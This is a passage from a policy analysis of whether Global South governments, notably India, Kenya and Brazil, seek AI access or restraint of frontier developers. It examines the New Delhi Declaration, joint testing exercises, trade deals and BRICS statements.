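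According to the plan, timing is critical. Economic pressure might work early on, but a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. The coalition would then have to back down or turn to more extreme measures, and most of its likely members are in no position to threaten a nuclear power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, avoids this confrontation by starting with the United States and China. Once those two had agreed, they would bring other potential developers into the treaty or suppress their work, using sanctions if necessary. The middle-power plan borrows its verification rules from the institute, but under the institute's draft, countries like Brazil would join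 an agreement that others had already made.

Whether the two superpowers would agree to pause may depend on how much they fear losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race for superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear this somewhat less, both would like a joint pause but neither dares to go first. If they fear it even less, they race, especially when neither is ahead.

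The model does not include third countries, but it suggests what they could try. It measures the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning, so a believable threat to shut the winner out of foreign markets should favour a pause much as greater fear would, because it would make winning less valuable. Such a threat would be hard to make believable to a government that expects victory to make it all-powerful. Outsiders could also try to persuade both governments that the danger is real, although the US government would probably not listen to Brazil's if it had ignored its own scientists.

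The most recent appeals, from September 2026, focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other groups during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit it as they came together on AI. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) made a similar appeal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, in response to the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that heads of state had issued that month. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), also at the institute, had welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and capacity building but wanted practical solutions.

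Such appeals work only if they reach a government with authority over the companies, and Britain has far more access to Washington than Kenya does. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to press for guardrails against loss of control, and says that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

### Bletchley and the Safety Report

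Supporters of the hopeful view can also point to what governments have already done. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models in the Bletchley Declaration, which they agreed at Britain's AI safety summit. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed. South Africa, Egypt and Qatar did not, but Britain chose whom to invite, so their absence does not show that they were less worried.

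The same seven countries nominated experts to the panel that advised on the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025. India, for instance, nominated Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The nominations show that these governments wanted to follow the evidence on catastrophic risk, or at least to be represented in discussions of it.

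Neither step required much of them. The declaration gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities, but it placed no obligations on them and required no signatory to impose penalties. It also included support for helping developing countries build their AI capacity, so a government interested only in access had a reason to sign. The Safety Report made no policy recommendations, and nominating an adviser to it committed a country to nothing. The United States and China also signed the declaration, and their companies went on to build much more powerful models.

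## The view that access and a seat at the table lead to restraint

Some officials and researchers think a government does not have to choose between access and safety, because it needs chips, training and a place in negotiations before it can restrain anyone. A ministry with no AI experts cannot tell whether a developer's safety claims are true, and a country with no say over AI standards cannot tighten them.

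Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, makes a version of the argument in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to compute and data is also essential. The South Centre told the Geneva dialogue that progress on its requests, including a role in setting safety approaches, depended on closing gaps in infrastructure, compute, finance and skills. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which countries with few resources get little say over the rules, and the rules then favour countries with more.

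Ministers have a reason to like this argument, since it lets them present a request for chips as a contribution to safety. The argument is right only if states that gain capacity use it to test AI systems independently and the results lead them to ask for restraint. It also requires states that help write the rules to enforce them.

### From capacity to independent testing

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute with enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written on behalf of youth groups before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Podar, Baffour and colleagues asked rich countries to help set up such institutes across the Global South.

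Kenya already has a seat at the table, and its experience is the best evidence on this step of the argument. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three exercises in which government AI safety institutes tested models together, along with 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. In the February 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff labelled models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. By the July exercise, they were designing new tests for AI agents on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But there is no record that Kenya ran a model in either exercise. The institutes in charge ran the Kenyan tests and scored them with their own tools, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

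National income does not fully explain this, because Canada has no record of running a model in these exercises either. Adan and colleagues think that control over the computers, models and scoring rules matters more than taking part. Among the 12 projects, African teams that designed a test but relied on others' infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as the researchers admit, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

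Only two projects earned a high independence rating. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of GPU time, and a South African university team built a benchmark for detecting sentiment in text. Both projects were cheap and useful, but neither would show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the five benchmarking projects has a record of access to a model before release, so their results came too late to affect the developer's decision to release the model.

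A government can also have the skills to test a model and still not get access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute got access and published an evaluation, and that Anthropic offered access to the EU after talks, while most other governments had none. Singapore had helped to lead all three joint testing exercises, but a minister told its parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos, according to ORF Middle East. Buying more chips would not have given Singapore access, because Anthropic decided who could use the model.

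Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, doubt that capacity is the main obstacle. Over ten years, they found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They blame this on the fact that nobody requires audits and pays for them, and they want development banks and charities to make their funding conditional on independent evaluation. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits, so it would benefit from that change. But Brazil's national AI plan supports their diagnosis. It commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5%, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight. A government with those priorities might well spend any extra money on something other than testing.

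### From testing to informed demands

Even when somebody tests a system, the results may not lead to any demand. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of software that a Latin American country used to score 3.9 million children for welfare risks. Eticas found that the software in practice detected poverty, but nobody released the report.

Testing for fraud and impersonation is a sensible priority for Kenya, but the results will mostly support demands about local harms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticize the safety institutes for the opposite bias, because their mandates cover frontier dangers such as biological misuse and leave out systems already in use. A new institute with a few dozen staff would have to choose between testing for local harms and testing for frontier dangers, and its government may care more about the harms that voters can see.

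Mythos is a rough test of this step because it made a danger visible to governments. In May, Chaudhuri responded in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (2026) by arguing for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest model, Fable 5, and the Indian government began planning AI infrastructure under its own control, as Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The two countries were also discussing a framework for sharing frontier AI, according to the Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026).

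Washington had lifted the export controls by 1 July (webindia123, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). By then India's IT ministry had started using other frontier models to look for weaknesses in critical software (Gupta, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, 2026). This was reasonable, since a country needs good tools to find its security flaws before criminals do. But the ministry was testing Indian software, not Anthropic's model, and none of these steps required Anthropic to be more careful.

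At least one Indian think tank has linked India's role in the AI industry to demands for restraint, as this view predicts. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* cites a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety. It argues that India "can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders" because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. India evidently has people who understand the risk, so a lack of expertise cannot be the only reason a government would ask for access instead of restraint.

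An informed demand may also fail because the country making it lacks leverage. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht warns that safety advocates who still count on such leverage are losing credibility with the governments they hope to persuade.

### From a seat to rules that states enforce

Podar and colleagues argue that states are less likely to comply with an agreement that looks Western or neo-colonial. Companies can also move their activities to countries that the rules don't cover. In the 1980s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade.

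The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a good precedent for hazards that are physically shipped across borders. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, yet an importing country can still refuse a shipment at its own port. Ghana has no similar way to stop a dangerous model from being trained in Texas. Giving countries a say in AI rules should help more with the data centres they host and the AI services companies sell within their borders, since their own officials would have to enforce those rules.

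Podar and colleagues also cite the 2018 Global Compact for Migration to show that agreements need broad support, but it is a poor example of what including the Global South achieves. Developing countries took part in the negotiations from the start, and the compact still lost the support of the United States and several European governments. An AI treaty could lose their support too, and losing the United States would damage it most.

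There is hardly any evidence on this step from AI itself, because so few binding rules exist for anyone to enforce.

### Asking for both at once

If a developer state can grant both access and restraint with little sacrifice, a government that asks for both together no longer has to give up one to get the other.

Suppose a group of countries has sites and votes that are worth $10 billion to the United States. The group asks for chips, which would cost Washington $3 billion, and for a rule that outside experts must test American models before release, which would cost $2 billion. Washington comes out $5 billion ahead by agreeing, and the group gets both the chips and the rule. Now suppose the group instead asks for a one-year halt to training more powerful models, which would cost $40 billion, four times what its sites and votes are worth.

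| Package (invented figures, in $ billion) | Value to Washington | Cost of chips | Cost of restraint | Net gain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and outside tests | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Washington can accept both |
| Chips and a one-year halt | 10 | 3 | 40 | –33 | Washington refuses, or offers chips alone |

Washington can refuse the halt, then offer the chips alone and gain $7 billion. The group must then either get nothing or drop its demand for restraint. If its members badly need chips, they will probably drop the demand.

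The cheaper package could also fail. Washington would gain $7 billion by supplying only chips, compared with $5 billion if it also agreed to the tests, so it may wait to see whether the group gives in. Washington gains nothing if the group walks away, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the group giving in exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. A group known for settling for chips will be offered only chips, even when the tests it wants would cost Washington little.

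Most published proposals use access to influence the countries that receive it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, discuss a "grand bargain" in which states get AI's benefits if they join international safety efforts. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that sharing technology could persuade states far from the frontier to join.

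These deals could keep dangerous projects from spreading to new countries, but they would not make OpenAI more careful unless they also bound the United States. They also give developer states another source of power. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that comes to depend on shared benefits could lose them or face pressure to change its policies.

The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is closer to what a worried non-developer state would want. It combines a limit on the computing power developers could use for advanced AI with a promise to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. But the draft is weak on access, because its members would only have to "collaborate in good-faith" on sharing those benefits.

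### Would open models make the world safer?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download, could make AI less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. Most others cannot train a frontier model, so downloading a model is one of their best ways to get AI they control. If they cannot do so legally, people may turn to smuggled chips, unapproved services and unsupervised suppliers.

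The evidence that restrictions drive AI use underground is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. This shows that people evade chip controls, but not that the controls increased the overall danger. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one, so keeping a model closed does not fully protect it. But OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses its fine-tuning service, which no one can do to a person running a downloaded copy of an open model.

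Dennis and colleagues make the main objection, which is that sharing powerful AI gives more people the chance to misuse it, and nobody can recall copies of a model once it is released. The harm could be worse in poorer countries, which have less money to respond. Sharing compute can also bring more competitors to the frontier, which may push companies to cut back on safety tests. Cloud compute is easier to control than a downloaded model because the provider can check what customers are training and cut off their access.

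Gomes accepts that the benefits and dangers of open models can't be separated, and proposes that an international body oversee chips that can verify what they are running. Getting these chips into the world's hardware would take years, and compressed open models already run on ordinary computers.

Open models have one clear advantage for safety, which is that anyone can examine them without asking permission. Kenya's institute could study a Chinese open model as thoroughly as it liked, including its inner workings. For a model well behind the frontier, this advantage probably justifies some extra misuse. But openly releasing a model like Mythos would have let criminals use it to look for flaws in hospital software before most hospitals had time to fix them.

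### What civil society asks for

Campaigners in the Global South want much of the same access that their governments want, but they are tougher on companies. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement for the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, which their African partner CIPESA (2026) published. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

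The statement calls for a global public computing facility, support for locally led AI, and a requirement that developers follow the precautionary principle. It also calls for a binding UN treaty to hold multinational companies responsible for human rights abuses and environmental damage, and for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems such as spyware, social scoring, remote biometric recognition and AI-driven autonomous weapons. Some governments in the Global South buy surveillance tools of this kind, which may help explain why the South Centre's seven requests did not include a moratorium.

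The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* would extend moratoriums to the development of harmful systems, so that companies could not test them in countries with weaker protections. It also asks for funding for regional testing centres, led by developing countries, that could evaluate AI before it is used in policing, health or welfare. This request is more specific than a general call for capacity building, and a donor could check whether the tests took place.

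Most of these demands are about local harms, and neither document mentions AI escaping human control. The closest to a demand for restraint is in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), by five coalitions that are not all from the Global South. It calls for precaution to be the baseline for developing AI as well as deploying it, and suggests banning or suspending systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Such a ban could hold back a frontier model. But campaigners have no chips, sites or UN votes to trade for it, so they would first have to persuade a government that has them.

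### Four points of dispute

The three views lead to different expectations about what governments have done and will do.

| Question | If access comes first | If states will restrain developers | If access leads to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do these states demand? | Mostly chips, money and skills | Tests and limits on frontier developers | Access and restraint together |
| Do their demands change when danger becomes visible? | Little, or towards more access | Towards restraint | Towards restraint, especially where states can test models |
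| Do offers of access dissolve pressure for restraint? | Yes | No, if states are worried enough or act together | No, because access helps them make better demands |
| Have blocs focused on development restrained technology exporters before? | They mostly won money and exemptions | Yes, when they feared the harm | Yes, when somebody paid them to take part |

The hardest question for people who hope that access will lead to restraint is what a country does after it is offered chips. They have a good case if the country gets the chips and uses some of them to test foreign models. But if it stops mentioning tests once the data centre is under construction, the chips were enough to make it drop the issue.

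## What India has asked for

India set the agenda of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, so its record gives unusually direct evidence of what a government without a frontier developer wants. The summit followed the global AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and was the first of the series in the Global South.

Seven working groups, each with an Indian chair or co-chair, prepared the summit's documents, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on Sunil Abraham's website. Brazil and Japan helped lead the group on safety, and Egypt and Kenya helped lead the group on access to AI resources.

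### Thirteen sentences

The main result was the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its seven thematic sections, or pillars, contain 13 sentences in which the endorsers "recognize", "underscore" or "take note of" something. These sentences are the closest the text comes to making commitments.

| Pillar | What the endorsers support | Access | Local harm |
|---|---|---|---|
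| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI resources; a charter on spreading them | 2 | 0 |
| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI | 1 | 0 |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary industry measures and suitable policies; a shared collection of tools and benchmarks | 0 | 2 |
| Science | More research infrastructure; a network of scientific institutions | 2 | 0 |
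| Access for social empowerment | Joint work on AI adoption; a platform for sharing lessons | 2 | 0 |
| Human capital | Guides to training and retraining workers | 1 | 0 |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient AI; principles for it; a guide to AI infrastructure | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 9 | 4 |

Nine of the 13 sentences are about access and four are about local harm. None contains a request for a seat where states make AI rules, or for frontier developers to test, disclose, slow or stop anything because of catastrophic risk.

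Several of these items could be classified differently. The guides to retraining could count as protection against job loss, but the only purpose given in the text is preparation for "a future AI driven economy", so they count here as access. The sentences on energy start from AI's growing demand for power and natural resources, a domestic harm, but the same pillar also includes a promise that affordable systems will widen access. A country would use the collection of tools mainly to check the AI that its own hospitals and banks buy, though the collection could also count as access because it is open to everyone.

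No sentence counts as restraint, however the doubtful ones are classified. Counting them all as access gives 12 sentences for access and one for local harm, while counting them all as local harm gives seven for access and six for local harm.

The sentence that comes closest to calling for restraint recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. This could cover a developer's safety tests, but the sentence leaves the measures to companies and mentions no catastrophic danger, and a developer could do nothing without breaching it.

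The words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. Some press reports gave a different impression. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but neither is in the text.

Sunil Abraham's website lists how often words like "safety" and "risk" appear in the main documents of each summit. "Safety" or "safe" appears 82 times for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for Delhi. "Risk" falls from 57 to 26 to one to none over the same four summits. These are raw totals from texts of different lengths, and at least one total in the table is wrong. It shows no uses of "open" for Delhi, although the Delhi declaration praises open-source AI. Still, the drop to zero for "safety" is real, and most of the decline came before India took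 over as host.

### What changed in the drafts

The surviving drafts do not show that India started with a stronger declaration, though governments often weaken such texts in the last days of negotiation. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a version that EU officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before leaders met. Its section on secure and trusted AI matches the final one word for word. Elsewhere, the only differences are spelling corrections, small grammatical fixes and the list of endorsers. A second Council document, dated 13 February, has the same text.

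Any softening therefore happened earlier, and there are signs that some did. The EU's copy of 10 February was already labelled "revised". CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), an event page from a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, shows that the responsible working group was still using the name "Safe & Trusted AI" in December. By February the pillar was called "Secure and Trusted AI".

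*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports two more changes. The negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and the word "inclusivity", a theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, does not appear in the final text. DGA Group attributes this to outside pressure but does not give a source or say who applied it. The pressure may well have come from the United States, which had already dropped "safety" from the name of its AI safety institute and whose delegation in Delhi argued against what it saw as excessive regulation.

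If Washington did insist on the changes, the declaration understates how much India cared about safety, though probably not by much. Under either name, the commons is a place to find tools and benchmarks, which a country could use without asking OpenAI or Google to do anything.

### What the documents do

The declaration is not binding, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its endorsers "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in UN practice means neither approval nor rejection.

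The main measure on access is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, where "diffusion" means the spread of AI into ordinary use. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) describes the charter as promoting affordable access to foundational AI resources and supporting innovation that suits local needs. The declaration adds that this should respect national laws, but it does not specify who will supply or pay for the chips.

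Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who co-chaired the working group on access, outlined a more concrete idea, a platform called Maitri that would share compute, data and models between countries as public goods, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. A South Centre brief describes the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General called for in New Delhi that week. The declaration includes neither, so it is weak even on access, which takes up most of the text.

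The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform where governments can find uses of AI that have worked elsewhere and copy them. It opened at the summit with examples from farming, health care, education and public administration. A health ministry in Kenya could use it to find a screening tool that worked in an Indian hospital. The platform might be very useful, but it does not address how companies build frontier models.

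India also obtained promises from developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models, to help governments understand AI's effect on jobs, and to improve their testing in languages and cultures that current tests neglect. According to the South Centre brief, companies are to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which, like the commitments, is voluntary.

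These commitments are harder to classify than anything in the declaration, because they ask frontier developers to test and disclose. But their purpose is to learn about jobs and make models work better in languages such as Hindi, so they are demands about local harm and access. India asked for different commitments from many of the same companies that, at the Seoul summit in 2024, had promised to define intolerable risks and not to deploy a model if they could not reduce those risks enough.

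### Who signed

Reports give different numbers of signatories, partly because governments kept joining. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw first announced 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU. The foreign ministry's list of 92 signatories consists of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The South Centre brief gives the total as 92 countries, counting the two organisations as countries.

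The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed the declaration. At the Paris summit a year earlier, 61 countries had backed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. India wanted a longer list of signatories, and its government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

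Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the United States would almost certainly not have signed a text with firm demands on developers. India could have gone without the American signature, as France had, and published a stronger text with fewer signatories.

### What India traded for

The summit was much more productive in attracting investment. Vaishnaw said that India expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. According to Nolan, the largest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion by 2035). If the spending were spread evenly, those pledges would bring in a little over $50 billion in the first two years, so the minister's figure depends on a lot of other money arriving quickly.

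Foreign companies made smaller or vaguer promises. Microsoft had already committed $17.5 billion to India in 2025. The investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian cloud company, and the chip maker AMD agreed to deploy up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity with Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI became the first customer of Tata's data-centre business. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said India was now its second-largest market. Nolan mentions no safety condition on any of these deals.

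India's bargain with the American government is better evidence because both sides wrote it down. Under the chip rule that Washington issued in January 2025 and soon abandoned, India was among the countries facing a quota. A year later it had terms it liked better. In early February 2026, the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) promised a significant increase in trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods. India in turn said it intended to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other products over five years. It also agreed to end restrictive import licensing for American communications and computing equipment, as Aryan (2026) reported in *Business Standard*.

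The two governments also promised to deal with "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade. If India ever required outside tests of American models before they were sold, American companies could complain that the rule was burdensome. The sentence on GPUs promises India more chips but gives no figure that India could hold Washington to.

On 20 February, the last day of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries seeking secure supply chains for chips and AI. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described the signing as a reset after quarrels over tariffs and India's purchases of Russian oil. India's foreign ministry spoke of supply chains, critical minerals and "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reported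 that in November India also signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

The US-India AI Opportunity Partnership, an addendum to Pax Silica, goes furthest against restraint. According to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, the two governments reject what they call the "paralysis of fear" and promise to align their regulation. They also pledge an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India could have signed a chip deal that took no position on fear or regulation. Accepting this language made it harder for India to explain a later campaign for limits on American developers.

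India had leverage in its negotiations. ISAS (2026), a South Asia institute in Singapore, argues that Washington finds India indispensable for its engineers, data and enormous market. India could have used that leverage to ask for outside safety tests as well as chips.

India's silence about restraints on AI in its trade talks with Washington is weaker evidence of what it wants than the text it wrote for its own summit. The talks also covered oil, aircraft and tariffs, and a negotiator trying to lower tariffs has little reason to add a demand that the other side is sure to resent. Washington was offering chips and supply chains, and was not offering restraint in exchange for anything.

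### The AI Safety Institute

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It works as a hub for universities and other partners and, unlike the British institute, has no large central laboratory. The early projects under the government's safety programme covered topics such as bias, privacy, deepfakes and algorithm auditing. One team set out to build a tool to probe language models for security weaknesses, which is closer to the British institute's work.

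Most of this is useful work on local harm, but none of it involves testing frontier models for catastrophic risk. The international network of safety institutes had ten founding members, including Kenya but not India.

Even a well-funded institute would need Anthropic's permission to test a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview. Chaudhuri proposed the trusted corridor to get India that kind of access. If India gets it, the institute could show whether access leads to testing.

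### Why India moved the summits away from safety

The government's main argument is that India has limited time to use AI to grow rich. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said in September 2025 that AI was probably the last chance for the Global South "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", according to the Atlantic Council. Countries that are still young and poor have a few decades in which most of their people are of working age. On this view, India could permanently lose growth if it delays adopting AI.

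Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, who work on the IndiaAI Mission, add that computing power is concentrated in rich countries. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* quotes their figures, which put 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems in rich countries and less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity in low-income countries. They want developing nations to go from "AI takers" to "AI makers". They also call for global cooperation on safety and evaluation standards.

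Indian leaders talk about AI risk fairly often. At the Paris summit, Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage it, according to The Wire's *Paris AI Summit*. Vaishnaw opened the Delhi summit by saying that countries must find collective solutions for mitigating risks and put human safety at the heart of AI. Neither idea appeared in the declaration, at least in those words. The speeches were more cautious than the declaration, which was in turn more cautious than the deal with Washington. This is roughly what one would expect if India worries about AI but will not give up much to reduce the risks.

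Many critics thought the summit had asked too little of the companies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that it had produced "another round of generic voluntary promises", and saw the American signature as proof that the industry approved of the agenda. Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national-security risks in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had made it into the official outcome. DGA Group likewise found that these dangers came up often at side events but hardly at all among the political leaders.

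Others objected to the kind of access India was seeking. *Deccan Herald* ran an article titled *AI summit democratisation must mean power, not just access*. Vilas Dhar, a speaker at one of the summit's sessions, compared AI diffusion to trickle-down economics. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, argue that countries in the Global South keep offering their land, resources and populations to help others expand AI, and they see Pax Silica as an especially stark example. These critics want India to bargain harder, but mostly for control over AI at home, which would not slow down frontier developers in the United States.

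India's defenders reply that development was a proper subject for the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the summit established spreading AI's benefits as a legitimate way to organise global cooperation, which need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, welcomes the focus on diffusion and openness and describes rival powers' endorsement of a single text as a great sign. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points out that safety was still discussed, in panels on testing and in Bengio's presentation of the latest International AI Safety Report.

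DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the lack of commitments on enforceable safety standards, surveillance and lost jobs, but correctly notes that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding rules either. It would be unreasonable to blame India for failing to get a treaty in a week. However, Bletchley's signatories at least named the danger and said that frontier developers had a special responsibility for it. India could have kept that sentence without harming its farmers or hospitals, though it may have feared that the United States would then refuse to sign.

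India has shown that it will impose binding duties on technology companies when it cares enough about the harm. On 10 February, the day EU officials circulated the draft declaration, it announced some of the world's strictest rules on deepfakes, which give companies operating in India as little as three hours to take content down. Those companies want Indian users enough to accept such rules, and the government has so far used that leverage against deepfakes rather than the risk of losing control of AI.

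## What Brazil and the BRICS group have asked for

Brazil's government has criticized technology companies much more harshly than India's government has. But its complaints are mostly about who controls technology and how technology affects democracy, and they relate only loosely to the dangers of frontier AI.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was creating an oligopoly of knowledge, run by a few people and companies in even fewer countries. He wanted AI that reflected the Global South and a system for governing it in which every state was represented. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Lula told a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". At the General Assembly two months later, he defended the regulation of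 online platforms and promoted a bill to attract data centres.

These demands are for inclusion and protection from local harm. They overlap a little with concerns about catastrophic risk, because some researchers worry that a small group could use very capable AI to seize power permanently. Someone with that worry would agree with Lula about the millionaires. But Lula's remedy is to spread the technology and give more governments a say in it, which does not require anyone to build it more slowly.

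Brazil chaired the G20, the group of large economies, in 2024 and had a chance to set its agenda. Its priorities for the digital economy were getting people online, digital public services, the integrity of information, and AI for development and reducing inequality. They did not include the safety of frontier models. As chair, Brazil could have proposed a demand for restraint even if the United States and China, which are both members, had then blocked it from the final declaration.

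### What the leaders signed in Rio

BRICS, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had grown to 11 members by the Rio summit in July 2025, according to CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges*. The leaders addressed AI in a paragraph of the main *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) and at more length in a separate statement. Because Brazil chaired the summit, these texts are the best evidence of what Brazil could get other governments to sign.

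| What the leaders asked for | Kind of demand |
|---|---|
| Fair access to AI for countries at every level of development | Access |
| Open-source AI, with technology and knowledge shared worldwide | Access |
| Capacity building for developing countries | Access |
| AI governance led by the UN, with developing countries represented | Inclusion |
| Respect for national sovereignty and national rules | Inclusion |
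| Protection from excessive data collection, and fair payment for work that AI companies use | Local harm |
| Governance that mitigates "potential risks" | Unclear |

*BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), from Brazil's public news agency, highlighted the requests for open-source AI and UN leadership. This report counts open-source AI as access, as it did for the South Centre's requests, and open-source AI could work against restraint for the same reason.

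Sovereignty is harder to classify. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* lists it with development and ethical responsibility among the principles on which the leaders wanted to base global governance. It counts here as inclusion because it gives each government a say over AI on its own territory. Brazil could use that say to protect its citizens from harmful software, but China or the United States could cite the same principle to refuse foreign inspectors at a laboratory on its territory.

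The request for fair payment is meant to protect authors and musicians. It would cost frontier developers money, and a developer that had to pay for every book and song in its training data might train somewhat less, but paying would not prevent it from releasing a dangerous model.

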